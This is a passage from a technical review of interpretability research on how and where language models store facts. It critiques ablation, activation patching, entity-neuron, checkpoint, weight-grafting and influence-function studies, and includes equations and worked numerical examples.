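The representative case is the official languages of countries in OLMo-2-7B, an open model trained to follow instructions. Setting a site's components to zero reduced accuracy on its own fact and format by 29 to 89 per cent, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8 per cent. Copying the site's activity into the prompt without the subject recovered 69 to 102 per cent of the lost accuracy. A figure above 100 means the patched model did slightly better than the normal one. Other models and relations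 gave similar results, but in the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, the drops ranged from 10 to 93 per cent, so some sites there were barely necessary.

The ban on shared components doesn't explain the separation. When Elhelo and colleagues lifted it and retrained the masks, two sites for the same fact had on average only 5 per cent of their combined neurons in common. For random sets from the same layers, the figure was 0.4 per cent. The overlap is well above chance, which suggests a small common core, but most of each site was still separate.

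It is less clear that the sites are stores. Elhelo and colleagues consider an alternative in which one shared store holds the fact and each format has its own circuitry for reading it. Removing a format's circuitry should then damage every fact in that format, and removing the store should damage the fact in every format. Their masks had neither effect. But the specificity term trains each mask to avoid components whose removal would cause such widespread damage, so the search would have excluded a shared store if there were one. The masks show that an answer depends on some components specific to both the fact and the format, which a model with only shared stores and general reading circuitry would not have, but they don't rule out shared components as well.

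The researchers reply that a reader this specific would already encode which fact it serves, so the distinction between storing and reading doesn't affect their conclusion. That may be true, since their conclusion is about whether knowledge is independent of format, but the distinction matters for a claim about storage. A set of neurons could recognise a multiple-choice question about France's capital without holding anything about Paris, and the sufficiency test can't rule this out because the copied activity may carry an answer found elsewhere in the model.

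Elhelo and colleagues note that a subset of parameters that restores the answer need not "fully" encode the fact, since other parameters may contribute in ways the masks don't capture. They also did not count how many sites a fact has within one format. One could test this by excluding the components a trained mask selected and training another mask for the same fact and format. If this worked several times, there would be no more reason to call the first mask's components the site than any later mask's.

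### Facts that appear in one format first

A shared store also makes a prediction about training. Once a model can give France's capital in one format, it should be able to give it in any other format that it has learned to handle. Elhelo and colleagues tested this on 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, using 230 facts and six formats. If $E(f,t)$ is the first checkpoint at which the model reliably gives fact $f$ in format $t$, the prediction is

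$$E(f,t) \le \max\big(\text{first checkpoint for } f \text{ in any other format},\; \text{first checkpoint at which format } t \text{ works}\big)$$

A format works once the model reliably gives at least a quarter of the facts in it. "Reliably" means that the right answer's average probability over ten phrasings, adjusted for chance, exceeds 0.6. The researchers dropped cases that could not test the prediction, such as the format in which a fact first appeared, which left 1,031 pairs of fact and format. In 47.9 per cent of these pairs, the fact did not appear by the predicted checkpoint. The rate was 50.3 per cent in a model with 32 billion parameters.

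The threshold for counting a format as working makes this test hard for the shared-store view to pass. When a format first passes, the model may still fail on up to three-quarters of the facts in it. Any of these that it already gives in another format can count against a shared store, even if the model is just still bad at the new format. Some formats are also easier than others, which could produce failures too. Recognising Paris among four options takes less knowledge than producing it, so a single weak memory might be enough for multiple choice long before it is enough for an open question. The results partly fit this explanation, since facts that the model could first produce went on to appear in other formats more often than facts it could at first only recognise.

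A second analysis tested whether the probability of a right answer, on a logarithmic scale, is just the sum of how well the model knows the fact and how easy the format is for it. This was not the case at any checkpoint. In the final model, particular combinations of fact and format accounted for 23 per cent of the variation. This is some evidence of separate encodings, though a single store could produce part of this variation, because probabilities can't go above one and a well-known fact will therefore differ much less between formats than a half-known one.

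Elhelo and colleagues then let the models reason in writing before answering (chain-of-thought). For the countries of landmarks in Gemma-2-9B, removing the site for the tested format reduced the accuracy of direct answers by 20 to 72 per cent, but that of answers after reasoning by only 12 to 30 per cent. Removing the sites for other formats did more harm to answers after reasoning. When the researchers chose the most harmful of these removals for each fact, direct accuracy fell by at most 8 per cent, while accuracy after reasoning fell by 11 to 31 per cent.

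They conclude that written reasoning draws on encodings from several formats. The recovery supports this fairly well. The extra damage from other formats is harder to interpret, because reasoning can run to 200 tokens and a small disturbance has more chances to derail it. Either way, the practical consequence for a storage claim is that a model unable to answer directly after an ablation may still recover the fact if it is allowed to reason first.

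### Paths through several layers

Hochman and colleagues asked which whole layers a model needs at the subject's position, whereas Elhelo and colleagues looked for small sets of neurons. Hochman and colleagues used 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. One example was "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the models complete with "German".

The first operation, *lock*, copies the subject's vector after a given layer into all later layers, so the model can't process the subject any further. The earliest layer at which the model still answers "German" is where the subject's vector is ready. On average, this was layer 4.6 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen.

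The second operation, *isolate*, tests which of the earlier layers mattered. The experimenters choose a list of layers and pass the subject's vector directly from one to the next. The layers in between receive vectors from a prompt about somebody else, such as Bill Gates. If the model still answers "German" and not "English", the answer didn't depend on the skipped layers. To find the list, the experimenters start from the subject's embedding, skip as many layers as they can without changing the answer, and repeat this from the layer they reach.

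The resulting paths averaged 5.91 steps in LLaMA and 7.97 in Qwen, counting the embedding as a step, so for most facts no single layer was enough. The paths in LLaMA were less scattered than the paper's title suggests, since only a third of them skipped any layer, compared with 79 per cent in Qwen.

Hochman and colleagues infer that facts are distributed across the weights of several layers. But by their own account, a layer on the path may retrieve the attribute, prepare the subject's vector so that a later layer can retrieve it, or convert a retrieved value into a form the model can use. One layer that stores the whole fact and four that do the preparation and conversion would produce the same path length as five layers that each store part of it. So although the experiments rule out a single layer doing everything, a single layer could still store the fact.

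When Hochman and colleagues kept the subject's finished vector in the later layers but replaced its vectors in all the earlier layers with another person's, LLaMA failed on 44.5 per cent of prompts and Qwen on 56 per cent. Words later in the prompt apparently read the subject's vector at several depths. Restoring just one layer may therefore fail even if that layer contributes something essential.

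When Hochman and colleagues let the path end at any depth, they found a second sufficient set of layers for 80.1 per cent of facts in LLaMA and 82.7 per cent in Qwen. These second paths were longer, averaging 9.47 steps in LLaMA and 10.47 in Qwen, and ended around layers 14 and 18. For about a third of prompts, the early part of one path also worked when joined to the later part of the other.

A path counts as an alternative if it differs from the first at all, so the two may share the layer that holds the fact. The 80 per cent figure therefore does not measure the share of facts with a second copy. One of the researchers' checks also adds to their doubt that normal runs use these deeper layers. When they fed the skipped layers an earlier version of the subject's own vector instead of another person's, the alternative paths ended about three or four layers later. The first paths hardly changed,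 but the search had fixed their end points in advance. The depth of the alternative thus depends partly on what the experimenter feeds the skipped layers, which would be unexpected for a copy that the model regularly uses.

### One neuron for one entity

The single-entity neurons in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* give a much more compact picture. To find these "entity cells", the researchers ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every neuron's activity $z$ at the last token of the name, measured relative to its usual level. They scored each neuron by

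$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

so that a neuron ranks highly if it responds both strongly and steadily. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in the first six layers for 99 per cent of 200 well-known entities.

Multiplying the Barack Obama neuron's activity by −3 cut a score for the model's recall of facts about him from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this suppression test. To test sufficiency, the researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", gave the X the average vector of many entities, and switched on the neuron for the missing name. A right answer was among the model's top five predictions for 63.3 per cent of the 109 questions it could normally answer, compared with 1.8 per cent when they used the average vector alone or another entity's neuron.

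The gap is impressive, and the wrong-neuron control is a good one. But the researchers tried activation strengths between 1 and 200 for each entity and kept whichever worked best, which they acknowledge may exaggerate the effect. The effect was also much weaker in models other than Qwen2.5-7B. In the table, an injection counts as successful if it restores at least 30 per cent of the answer's normal probability and clearly beats both controls.

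| Model | Neurons that passed suppression, of 200 | Of those, entities that passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

OLMo looks like the best of the other families, but suppression in OLMo also hurt recall of the control entity. Qwen3-8B, a later model from the same family as Qwen2.5-7B, had similar early neurons with weaker causal effects. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B kept the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, which shows that the neurons survive further training but is not an independent replication.

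### Storing facts or giving access to them

An entity cell can't be the site of (Barack Obama, spouse, Michelle Obama) alone. The method selects neurons that respond the same way whichever attribute the prompt mentions, and a neuron always writes in the same direction, varying only in strength. If suppressing the cell stops the model from recalling Obama's wife, it should tend to stop the model from recalling his birthplace too. The cell would then fail a specificity test that includes other facts about the same subject.

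The component's output weights might contain a blend of all of Obama's facts, like the subject vectors in Ravfogel and colleagues' small transformers, or only a label that later layers use to look the facts up. The component would pass the suppression and injection tests in either case.

Some details favour the view that these neurons label entities rather than store facts about them. The same neuron ranked first for most misspellings of Obama's name, and likewise for Paris written in several scripts, as expected if the neurons identify entities. Stronger evidence comes from the full list of neurons, where the city of Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a top neuron that passed the suppression test for both. If that neuron stored the facts, its single output direction would have to blend the city's facts and also the club's. It seems more likely that the neuron marks something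 like "Madrid" and that other components supply the rest. These neurons are also in early layers, which leaves many later layers where a lookup could happen. None of this is conclusive. A direct test would be to teach the model a new fact about an entity and see whether the neuron's weights have to change.

The same distinction helps with an apparent conflict over attention layers. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models on 100 facts each and concluded that models based on Qwen keep a large part of their facts in early attention layers, whereas GPT and LLaMA models keep them mainly in MLP layers. Two of its experiments support this conclusion. Restoring early attention outputs at the last token of a noisy subject recovered much of the answer's probability in the Qwen models, and setting those outputs to zero across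 five neighbouring layers sharply reduced the number of subject-related words that the model predicted.

A third experiment pointed to the MLP layers instead. Choe and colleagues restored the subject's vector while holding one layer's output at its noisy value, to see how much of the recovery depended on that layer. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, doing this to the most influential attention layer reduced the recovery by 8 per cent, and doing it to the most influential MLP layer reduced it by 84 per cent. For a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the figures were roughly zero and 84 per cent. Choe and colleagues trust the zeroing experiment more, because they think information can get around a blocked attention layer by other routes. They may be right, but that would be another instance of redundancy, and it wouldn't establish that the attention weights hold facts.

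Early attention also assembles the subject's name, which would explain these results. The last token of "Angela Merkel" can't identify the person until attention has brought in the earlier tokens, so zeroing the attention outputs there would leave the model with only part of a name. On that reading, an MLP neuron may recognise the assembled name, and the facts could be in early attention, in the MLP or in later layers. The measure of subject-related words can't distinguish these possibilities, because it covers anything associated with the subject and not the object of one fact. The results also don't divide consistently by model family. LLaMA-3.2-3B depended on early attention in the zeroing experiment, and a larger DeepSeek model built on Qwen gave inconsistent results.

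### What a claim must say about copies and formats

A researcher who claims that a site stores a fact should specify whether it is the only site, one of several that the model uses, or a spare. Ablation can partly distinguish these cases if the experimenter removes sites in combination as well as one at a time. Removing a sole site should destroy the answer, and no other component should become important afterwards. If the model uses two copies, each should contribute something in an unmodified run, even if the answer survives the loss of either. A spare should matter only after the other site is removed. No search can rule out further copies, so the researcher must state how they looked for them and down to what size.

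The claim must also specify the formats in which it holds. Testing paraphrases of an open question isn't enough, since Elhelo and colleagues found sites that worked across unseen phrasings but had little effect on multiple choice. The format includes whether the model may reason in writing before answering. The facts that should stay unchanged must include other facts about the same subject, because otherwise a neuron that only detects mentions of France will be mistaken for the place where the model stores France's capital.

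The first section's invented claim about layer 5 could then read: "This piece of the matrix stores (France, capital, Paris) for open questions answered without written reasoning. Removing it cuts accuracy from 95 to below 10 per cent and leaves answers about France's language and currency unchanged. With the piece removed, a search of every other layer found no piece of the same size whose removal had a new effect." This claim is narrower than the original, but someone who wants to delete a private fact would learn from it that the model might still reveal the fact in a multiple-choice question.

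## Following a fact through training

Ablation and patching test a finished model, in which a component that stores a fact can look the same as one that only gives access to it. The two should differ in when they changed during training. If the weights at a site store the fact that Paris is the capital of France, they must have changed when the model learned it, and undoing that change should remove the fact. A component that only gives access to facts about countries could have formed earlier, while the model was learning other capitals, and need not change when the model learns another.

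A change at a site during training is evidence that the site stores a fact only if the change contains information about that particular fact. Nearly every weight changes a little at every training step, including weights at sites that don't store the fact. The mathematics of training gives some reason to expect that the change will contain such information.

### How a training step writes a key–value pair

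Let $a$ be the neuron activity in an MLP layer at one token position, and $W$ the layer's second matrix, so that the layer writes $m = Wa$ to the residual stream. A loss $L$ measures how badly the model predicted the next token. Write $\delta = \partial L / \partial m$ for the direction in which a small change to the layer's output would raise the loss fastest. Each output is $m_i = \sum_j W_{ij} a_j$, so the chain rule gives

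$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i a_j, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \delta a^T$$

Gradient descent moves the weights a small step $\eta$ in the opposite direction:

$$W' = W - \eta\, \delta a^T, \qquad W'a = Wa - \eta \lVert a \rVert^2 \delta$$

The weight change is a rank-one matrix with $a$ as its key and $-\eta\delta$ as its value. When the layer receives the same key again, its output is shifted in the direction that lowers the loss. ROME's edit has the same form, except that an experimenter searched for the value instead of letting the training text determine it.

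Training a model to predict "Paris" after "The capital of France is" adds one such term for every position that influenced the prediction. At "France", the value points in the direction that makes "Paris" more likely once attention carries it to the end of the prompt. Ordinary training can therefore attach a fact to its subject.

Take the small matrix for France and Italy again, but start it at zero, so that Rome and Paris are equally likely. For the usual loss, $\delta$ at the output is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. For France this is (0.5, 0.5) − (0, 1) = (0.5, −0.5). One step with $\eta = 1$ and the France key (1, 0) gives the first matrix below. A second step, on Italy and Rome with the overlapping key (0.6, 0.8), gives the other, in rounded numbers:

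$$\begin{pmatrix}-0.5&0\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix} \to \begin{pmatrix}-0.11&0.52\\0.11&-0.52\end{pmatrix}$$

After the first step, Paris led Rome by 1.0 for France. After the second, it leads by only 0.23. The final matrix also happens to be a single key–value pair, with the key (−0.11, 0.52), which belongs to neither country. Someone who had only the final matrix couldn't tell that training wrote it in two steps, or what the steps were. (With more than two possible answers the result would usually have a higher rank, but the steps would be no easier to recover.)

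Individual updates are much harder to recover from the weights after real training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, followed OLMo-7B, an open model trained on about 209 billion tokens in its first 50,000 steps. Each step covers roughly 4.2 million tokens, and each token can add a term to every MLP matrix. A matrix with a few thousand rows can't keep so many terms separate. The usual optimisers also rescale each weight's gradient and mix in gradients from earlier steps, so even a step on a single token is not exactly rank-one. The earlier layers also keep changing, so "France" gradually produces a different key, and an old key-value pair may respond to it less strongly.

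Some traces of the gradient remain in the weights in aggregate. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) compared attention weights in Pythia-1.4B with the leading term of the gradient, calculated from ordinary text. The two came to resemble each other closely, but more slowly in an early layer than in deeper ones. The comparison concerns general associations between tokens, however, and a single fact changes the weights far less.

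### Recall circuits form before the facts

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tested whether the machinery for recall comes first. They trained small transformers, most with 44 million parameters, on biographies of invented people (64,000 in the standard set-up). Each person had six random attributes, such as birthplace and employer. For each attribute of each person, they trained the model on 20 phrasings and tested it on five others. A model could do well only by knowing the individual, since no attribute followed from another.

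The models first learned the overall distribution of attributes. Their loss then plateaued at exactly the level an ideal model would reach using this distribution and no information about any individual. They began to learn who was born where only after this plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

To find out what was happening during the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues saved copies of a reference model at several points in its training. They then trained a new model from the same initial weights, but replaced its attention patterns with those a saved copy produced on the same text. Attention patterns determine how much each token reads from every other; the new model still had to learn everything else. It had no plateau when the patterns came from a copy saved after the reference model's plateau. The patterns improved mainly while the reference model's loss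 was flat.

The exceptions were the patterns from steps 500 and 1,000, which were worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage the reference model attended mostly to the words that indicate the type of attribute and little to the name. This fits the researchers' explanation of the plateau: until attention connects the name to the attribute prediction, $\delta$ at the name carries little useful signal, so prediction errors can't usefully adjust how the model processes the name.

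The experiment is good evidence that a router can form before the model learns the facts that depend on it, because the new model received finished attention patterns and still had to learn the facts. But it doesn't show that the facts are stored in the MLP layers, because the new model also learned its own embeddings and the attention matrices that determine what each head transmits, and any of these could hold facts. The reference model had also learned about the same people, so its later patterns may have contained some information about them. Patterns from a model trained on a different population would be a cleaner control.

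A further experiment points more directly to the MLP layers. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a trained model on new people, its performance on the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, while its attention patterns hardly changed. A tiny network without attention, trained on 8,192 random key–value pairs, forgot them in much the same way when it learned new pairs. The researchers infer that new pairs corrupt old ones in the MLP layers. This seems likely, although they acknowledge that their analysis of attention patterns is correlational and ignores the content that attention transmits.

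Larger models show a similar order. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) reports that when pretrained models continue training on new knowledge, attention heads that help move the answer into place emerge from almost nothing during an early phase, and the mix of heads then stabilises. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that heads for copying names likewise appear during or just before the emergence of the ability itself. Timing is therefore most useful for facts that a model learns late. When a model learns its first facts, the routes are still forming, so a router and a store may change together.

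### The first correct answer may come late

To use timing as evidence, we need to know when the model learned the fact. Its first correct answer can give the wrong date, as Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

A model trained on one biography per person, with the attributes always in the same order, predicted the first token of each attribute in the biographies more than 99 per cent of the time, but correctly answered only 9.7 per cent of questions about the held-out people. Many of those correct answers were birth dates, which always followed the name. A model with 682 million parameters that saw every biography 1,350 times did not do substantially better. When each person had five biographies, with different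 wording and the attributes shuffled, accuracy on the held-out people rose to 96.6 per cent.

Allen-Zhu and Li then trained simple classifiers to predict each attribute from the model's final layer at various points in a biography. In the model trained on single biographies, the employer classifier was right only about 2 per cent of the time until the token just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100 per cent. This model had the employer in its weights but apparently used the whole preceding text, including the birth date and university, as the key. The model trained on varied biographies also had the employer in its weights, but under a different key, since the classifier was almost always right immediately after the person's name.

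The model trained on varied biographies began answering questions about the held-out people during fine-tuning, even though the fine-tuning data contained no text about them. A researcher who dated these facts by the model's first answer would look for them in the weight changes from fine-tuning, although they were already in the model.

Recognition and recall also emerge at different times. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight open models only on statements of 150 invented facts, each phrased ten ways. They tested whether the models could produce an answer and whether they could judge if a proposed answer was right. All the models learned to judge answers before they learned to produce them, and for a while some judged well above chance while producing almost no correct answers. The training loss did not show this gap.

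These results agree with Elhelo and colleagues' finding that a fact often appears in one question format before another. Both findings are ambiguous, since a single memory that strengthens gradually could produce correct answers in the easier format first. Tracking the probability of the right answer in several formats would be safer than relying on when it passes some threshold.

When Davidson and colleagues replaced the answers in the training text with new ones, the models began producing the new answers but still accepted the old ones as correct. A change in a model's output therefore doesn't show that the old association is gone.

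### A forgotten fact can leave most of its trace

A model's ceasing to answer correctly is equally poor evidence of when a fact left its weights. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another, merging each weight update into the model before starting the next. The final model correctly answered 1 per cent of questions about the first nineteen facts when they taught every fact by repeating one statement in two formats, and 46 per cent when they used 24 varied examples for each fact.

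They also tracked the log-probability of one standard statement of each fact. The share of the original gain that survived is

$$\text{retained gain} = \frac{\log p_{\text{final}} - \log p_{\text{original}}}{\log p_{\text{after learning}} - \log p_{\text{original}}}$$

If learning a fact raised its log-probability from −40 to −10, and later training lowered it to −19.3, the retained gain would be 69 per cent. That was in fact the median across 54 cases, from three runs with repeated statements, in which the final model failed every held-out question about a fact. In 69 per cent of its wrong answers, the model gave content from a fact it had learned later. (The two 69s are a coincidence.)

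O'Neill and colleagues cautiously conclude that forgetting need not mean erasure. They tested one statement per fact, did not recover the lost answers, and did not identify a mechanism. Some of the retained gain might also be unrelated to the particular fact, because later training on similarly worded statements could make any such statement more likely. Measuring the gain for comparable facts that the model never learned would provide a baseline.

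How the researchers taught later facts mattered more than how they had taught the original one. After ten further facts taught by repetition, accuracy on the original was 9.0 per cent if they had taught it by repetition and 7.8 per cent if they had used varied examples. When they taught the later facts with varied examples, the figures were 47.8 and 44.2 per cent. An answer can disappear because of what the model learned afterwards, while much of the original record remains. When an experimenter undoes a weight change and the answer disappears, it is worth also checking whether the statement's probability has returned to its original level.

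### Swapping in the weights that changed

Fine-tuning provides what the final weights of a pretrained model lack, which is a complete record of the model before and after it learned a fact. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, used this record to test which changes matter. They fine-tuned four models of between 1.2 and 2.8 billion parameters on 1,000 invented facts about which actors had appeared together in a film. A typical test was "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", followed by the name of his invented co-star. The method has four steps:

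1. Keep both the original and the fine-tuned weights.
2. Choose which components to replace, and at which tokens of the prompt.
3. Process the prompt one token at a time. At each token, put the fine-tuned weights into the chosen components, run the model, save the results that later tokens will read through attention, and restore the original weights.
4. Check whether the right co-star is among the model's top five predictions.

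Nief and colleagues first replaced every component with its fine-tuned version, but only at some tokens. Using the fine-tuned weights at the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt nearly restored the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Using them at all the other tokens instead left accuracy near zero.

Using the fine-tuned weights at only one of the two places was sometimes enough. When they were enough at the actor's name, they must have added the co-star to the residual stream there, and the original weights extracted it later. The researchers call this route enrichment. When the fine-tuned weights were enough at the last token, they supplied the co-star even though the name had been processed by the original model, which had not been trained on the film. This recall route was much stronger in Gemma and Llama than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia.

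Both routes might depend on the same weight change, because a transformer applies the same matrices at every token. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the two routes are two copies of the fact. Replacing all the components at a token shows where in the prompt the model uses the change, but not which matrix contains it.

For the recall route, Nief and colleagues narrowed this down with two fine-tuned models. The "relation model" had seen each pair of actors in both orders. The "task model" had seen them in only one order, and models trained that way generally can't answer in the other. They then moved parts of the relation model into the task model at the last token. Moving the MLP layers and the attention output matrices, which write what attention has gathered into the residual stream, worked nearly as well as moving the full attention and MLP layers. In Gemma and Llama, moving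 only those from the last quarter of the layers produced most of the effect. The rest of attention had to be trained for the task but not for the particular pair.

This gives the components more specific roles than ablation had suggested. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* found that blocking attention did more harm than blocking MLP layers, which may only mean that the answer has to pass through attention. But the comparison doesn't isolate every trace of a fact, because the task model had already seen the same two actors together in the opposite order. Some of what the researchers transferred may have let the model recall that pair starting from the other actor.

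### What the weight difference adds

Call the change that training made $\Delta$, and the part of it at the tested site $\Delta_S$. An experimenter can add $\Delta_S$ to the original model, or subtract it from the fine-tuned one:

$$W_{\text{original}} + \Delta_S \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \Delta_S$$

The first operation tests whether the change at the site is sufficient, and the second tests whether it is necessary. Unlike activation patching, the first can show that the site doesn't just relay information stored elsewhere. If the original model has never encountered the invented facts, its other components can't supply the answers, so when changing one matrix makes it answer correctly for hundreds of these facts, the information must have come from that change.

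The weight difference also guards against override, because the change came from training, without an experimenter choosing the output. The evidence is weaker for real facts, because the original model may have already partly learned them. The weight change could then make stored information accessible, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's fine-tuning experiments.

But fine-tuned facts may not be typical of pretrained ones. Fine-tuning starts from a model that already has recall circuits and teaches a fact through a short burst of similar examples, whereas pretraining spreads the examples over billions of tokens of other text. This difference could affect where the model stores the fact. When Nief and colleagues fine-tuned more gently and mixed in ordinary text, each route became weaker on its own, though the two together still worked. Both routes were also weaker when the researchers taught Gemma about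 recent films from twenty Wikipedia articles and paraphrases of them. If the training method changes how much each route contributes, researchers can't assume that a result from fine-tuning holds for a pretrained fact such as France's capital.

### A design for a pretrained fact

The same two operations can be applied to a pretrained fact if a researcher has the right checkpoints. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that Pythia offers 154 for each model size, spread over 300 billion tokens, and notes limits on the availability of OLMo's earliest checkpoints. Pythia's average gap is therefore about 2 billion tokens, but the early gaps matter most. Liu and colleagues tested OLMo-7B every 1,000 steps up to step 50,000, by which point its accuracy on English facts had reached about 80 per cent, and it improved little afterwards.

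Even 1,000 steps of OLMo's training cover some 4 billion tokens, so reverting a whole matrix to the previous checkpoint would undo a great deal besides the fact. One could revert only the part that responds to the fact's key $k$:

$$W' = W_{\text{after}} - \frac{(W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}})\,k k^T}{k^T k}, \qquad W'k = W_{\text{before}}\,k$$

For this key, the matrix then returns what its earlier version would have returned, and inputs orthogonal to the key are unaffected. Unlike a ROME edit, the operation inserts no new answer. Its weakness is that $k$ comes from the later model. If the preceding layers have changed much between checkpoints, the earlier matrix never received that key in practice, which is another reason to use closely spaced checkpoints.

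The results would then separate several explanations, provided that the earlier model could already use a fact of this kind:

| What the change at the site did | Adding it to the earlier model | Undoing it in the later model |
|---|---|---|
| Stored the only copy of the fact | Fact appears | Fact disappears |
| Stored one of two sufficient copies | Fact appears | Fact survives |
| Opened a route to a fact stored elsewhere in the same interval | No fact | Fact disappears |
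| Opened a route to a fact already in the weights | Fact appears | Fact disappears |

The top and bottom rows predict the same results. To tell them apart, the researcher has to show that the earlier model didn't contain the fact. Low probabilities for the answer across many phrasings would help. A stricter check, modelled on Allen-Zhu and Li, is to fine-tune a copy of the earlier checkpoint on questions about other subjects and see whether it then gives the answer. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) classifies OLMo-7B's components at each checkpoint by whether they contribute to one fact or to many. This provides a further check, because a component that already contributed to many facts before the model learned this one is more likely to be a router.

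The design also needs control facts that the model did not learn in the same interval. They should involve the same relation and appear about equally often in the training text, because Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability that OLMo recalls it. A rare control fact might show little change at the site because it seldom appeared in training.

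Suitable controls seem to exist. The best frequency cut-off, 108 documents, correctly predicted recall for 82 per cent of the 1,197 facts that Liu and colleagues tested in English. Only seven of the errors were facts below the cut-off that the model recalled. The other errors, roughly 200, were facts that were common enough but that the model failed to recall. Some of these failures may reflect awkward questions, so facts that the model learned in a different interval would make a useful second control. Undoing the change from one interval should remove the facts the model learned then and spare those it learned earlier.

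The researcher should repeat the reversal at control sites, using changes of the same rank and similar size. The researcher should also reverse the changes at several layers together, in case one copy of the fact can substitute for another.

France's capital would be a poor first choice for this test. Zucchet and colleagues, summarising earlier work by Chang and colleagues, say that a model acquires a fact through many small increases in probability, with some forgetting between encounters. There may therefore be no single interval in which the model learned a very common fact, and undoing any one change would leave most of it in place. The test would be much more likely to find a site for a less common fact whose probability rises sharply between two late checkpoints.

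## Tracing a fact to its training documents

Checkpoints can show when the weights at a site changed, but not which text changed them. A matrix that changed while a model learned France's capital also changed in response to billions of other tokens. Training-data attribution estimates which training documents caused a given output. If documents about France and Paris changed the weights at a site but had little effect on control sites, that would link the site to the text that taught the model the fact.

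Linking a component's weights to training documents would help most in distinguishing components that store a fact from those that only route it. The weights of a component that looks up capitals in general should come from training on documents about many countries, whereas those of a store for one capital should come mainly from documents about that capital. But most attribution research addresses only which documents a fact came from, and nobody appears to have tested whether this predicts where the model stores it.

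### Influence as a product of gradients

The direct way to measure a document's influence is to train the model again without it. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

Let $g_z$ be the gradient of the loss on a training document $z$, and let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss over the whole training set. The Hessian records how sharply that loss curves as the weights move. If the document counts for slightly more in training, by an amount $\epsilon$, the best weights shift by about

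$$\Delta\theta = -\epsilon\, H^{-1} g_z$$

The inverse Hessian keeps the shift small in directions where the rest of the training data would resist it. Now take a query $q$, which is a question with its answer, and let $g_q$ be the gradient of the loss on that answer. The answer's log-probability changes by $\epsilon$ times the influence

$$I(z,q) = g_q^T H^{-1} g_z$$

so a document with positive influence makes the answer more likely. With $N$ training documents, adding another copy of $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon = 1/N$, and removing it to $\epsilon = -1/N$.

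Suppose a model has only two weights, one in layer 1 and one in layer 2. Let $g_q$ be (1, 1) and $g_z$ be (2, 0.5), and let the loss have curvature 2 in the first weight and 0.5 in the second, with no interaction between them. The influence is

$$I = \frac{1 \times 2}{2} + \frac{1 \times 0.5}{0.5} = 1 + 1 = 2$$

Each layer contributes half of the total influence. Multiplying the gradients without the Hessian would have put layer 1's share at 80 per cent. The Hessian corrects for the flatter loss in layer 2, where a gradient of a given size moves the weight four times as far.

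### Splitting influence by layer

A model with billions of weights has a Hessian with billions of rows and columns, which nobody can compute in full. The approximation that Grosse and colleagues use treats the layers as independent, so that $H$ consists of separate blocks, one for each layer or smaller group of weights. Influence then splits into a sum over layers:

$$I(z,q) \approx \sum_{\ell} g_{q,\ell}^T H_\ell^{-1} g_{z,\ell}$$

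Each term depends only on gradients and curvature within one layer, so if a fact is stored at the claimed site, the documents that teach it should exert most of their influence through that site.

Ignoring interactions between layers can distort the split badly. Return to the two-weight model and add an interaction of 0.5:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix}2&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1}g_z = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad I = 1$$

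All of the influence now comes from layer 1. The block approximation would still give a total of 2 and attribute half of it to layer 2, whose weight doesn't change. The interaction means that the two layers partly overlap in their effects, so changing one reduces the need to change the other. The approximation is therefore least trustworthy when several layers could each supply the fact. Hochman and colleagues found redundant paths, which make this a real possibility.

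Influence functions also assume that training has reached a unique optimum, which is false for large language models. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates match actual retraining poorly. The estimates instead approximate a smaller change, in which the model learns a little more from the document while its weights and outputs stay close to what they were. The researchers expect the estimates to miss events such as the formation of a complex circuit. The layer-by-layer split thus describes where a trained model would learn more from the same text, which may not be where the original learning happened.

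### Why a document without the fact can score highly

Since the gradient for one matrix at one token is a key–value pair, $\delta a^T$, the product of two such gradients separates into two factors. Leaving out the Hessian,

$$g_q \cdot g_z = (\delta_q \cdot \delta_z)(a_q \cdot a_z)$$

A document scores highly if it calls for a similar change in the output and does so in response to a similar key.

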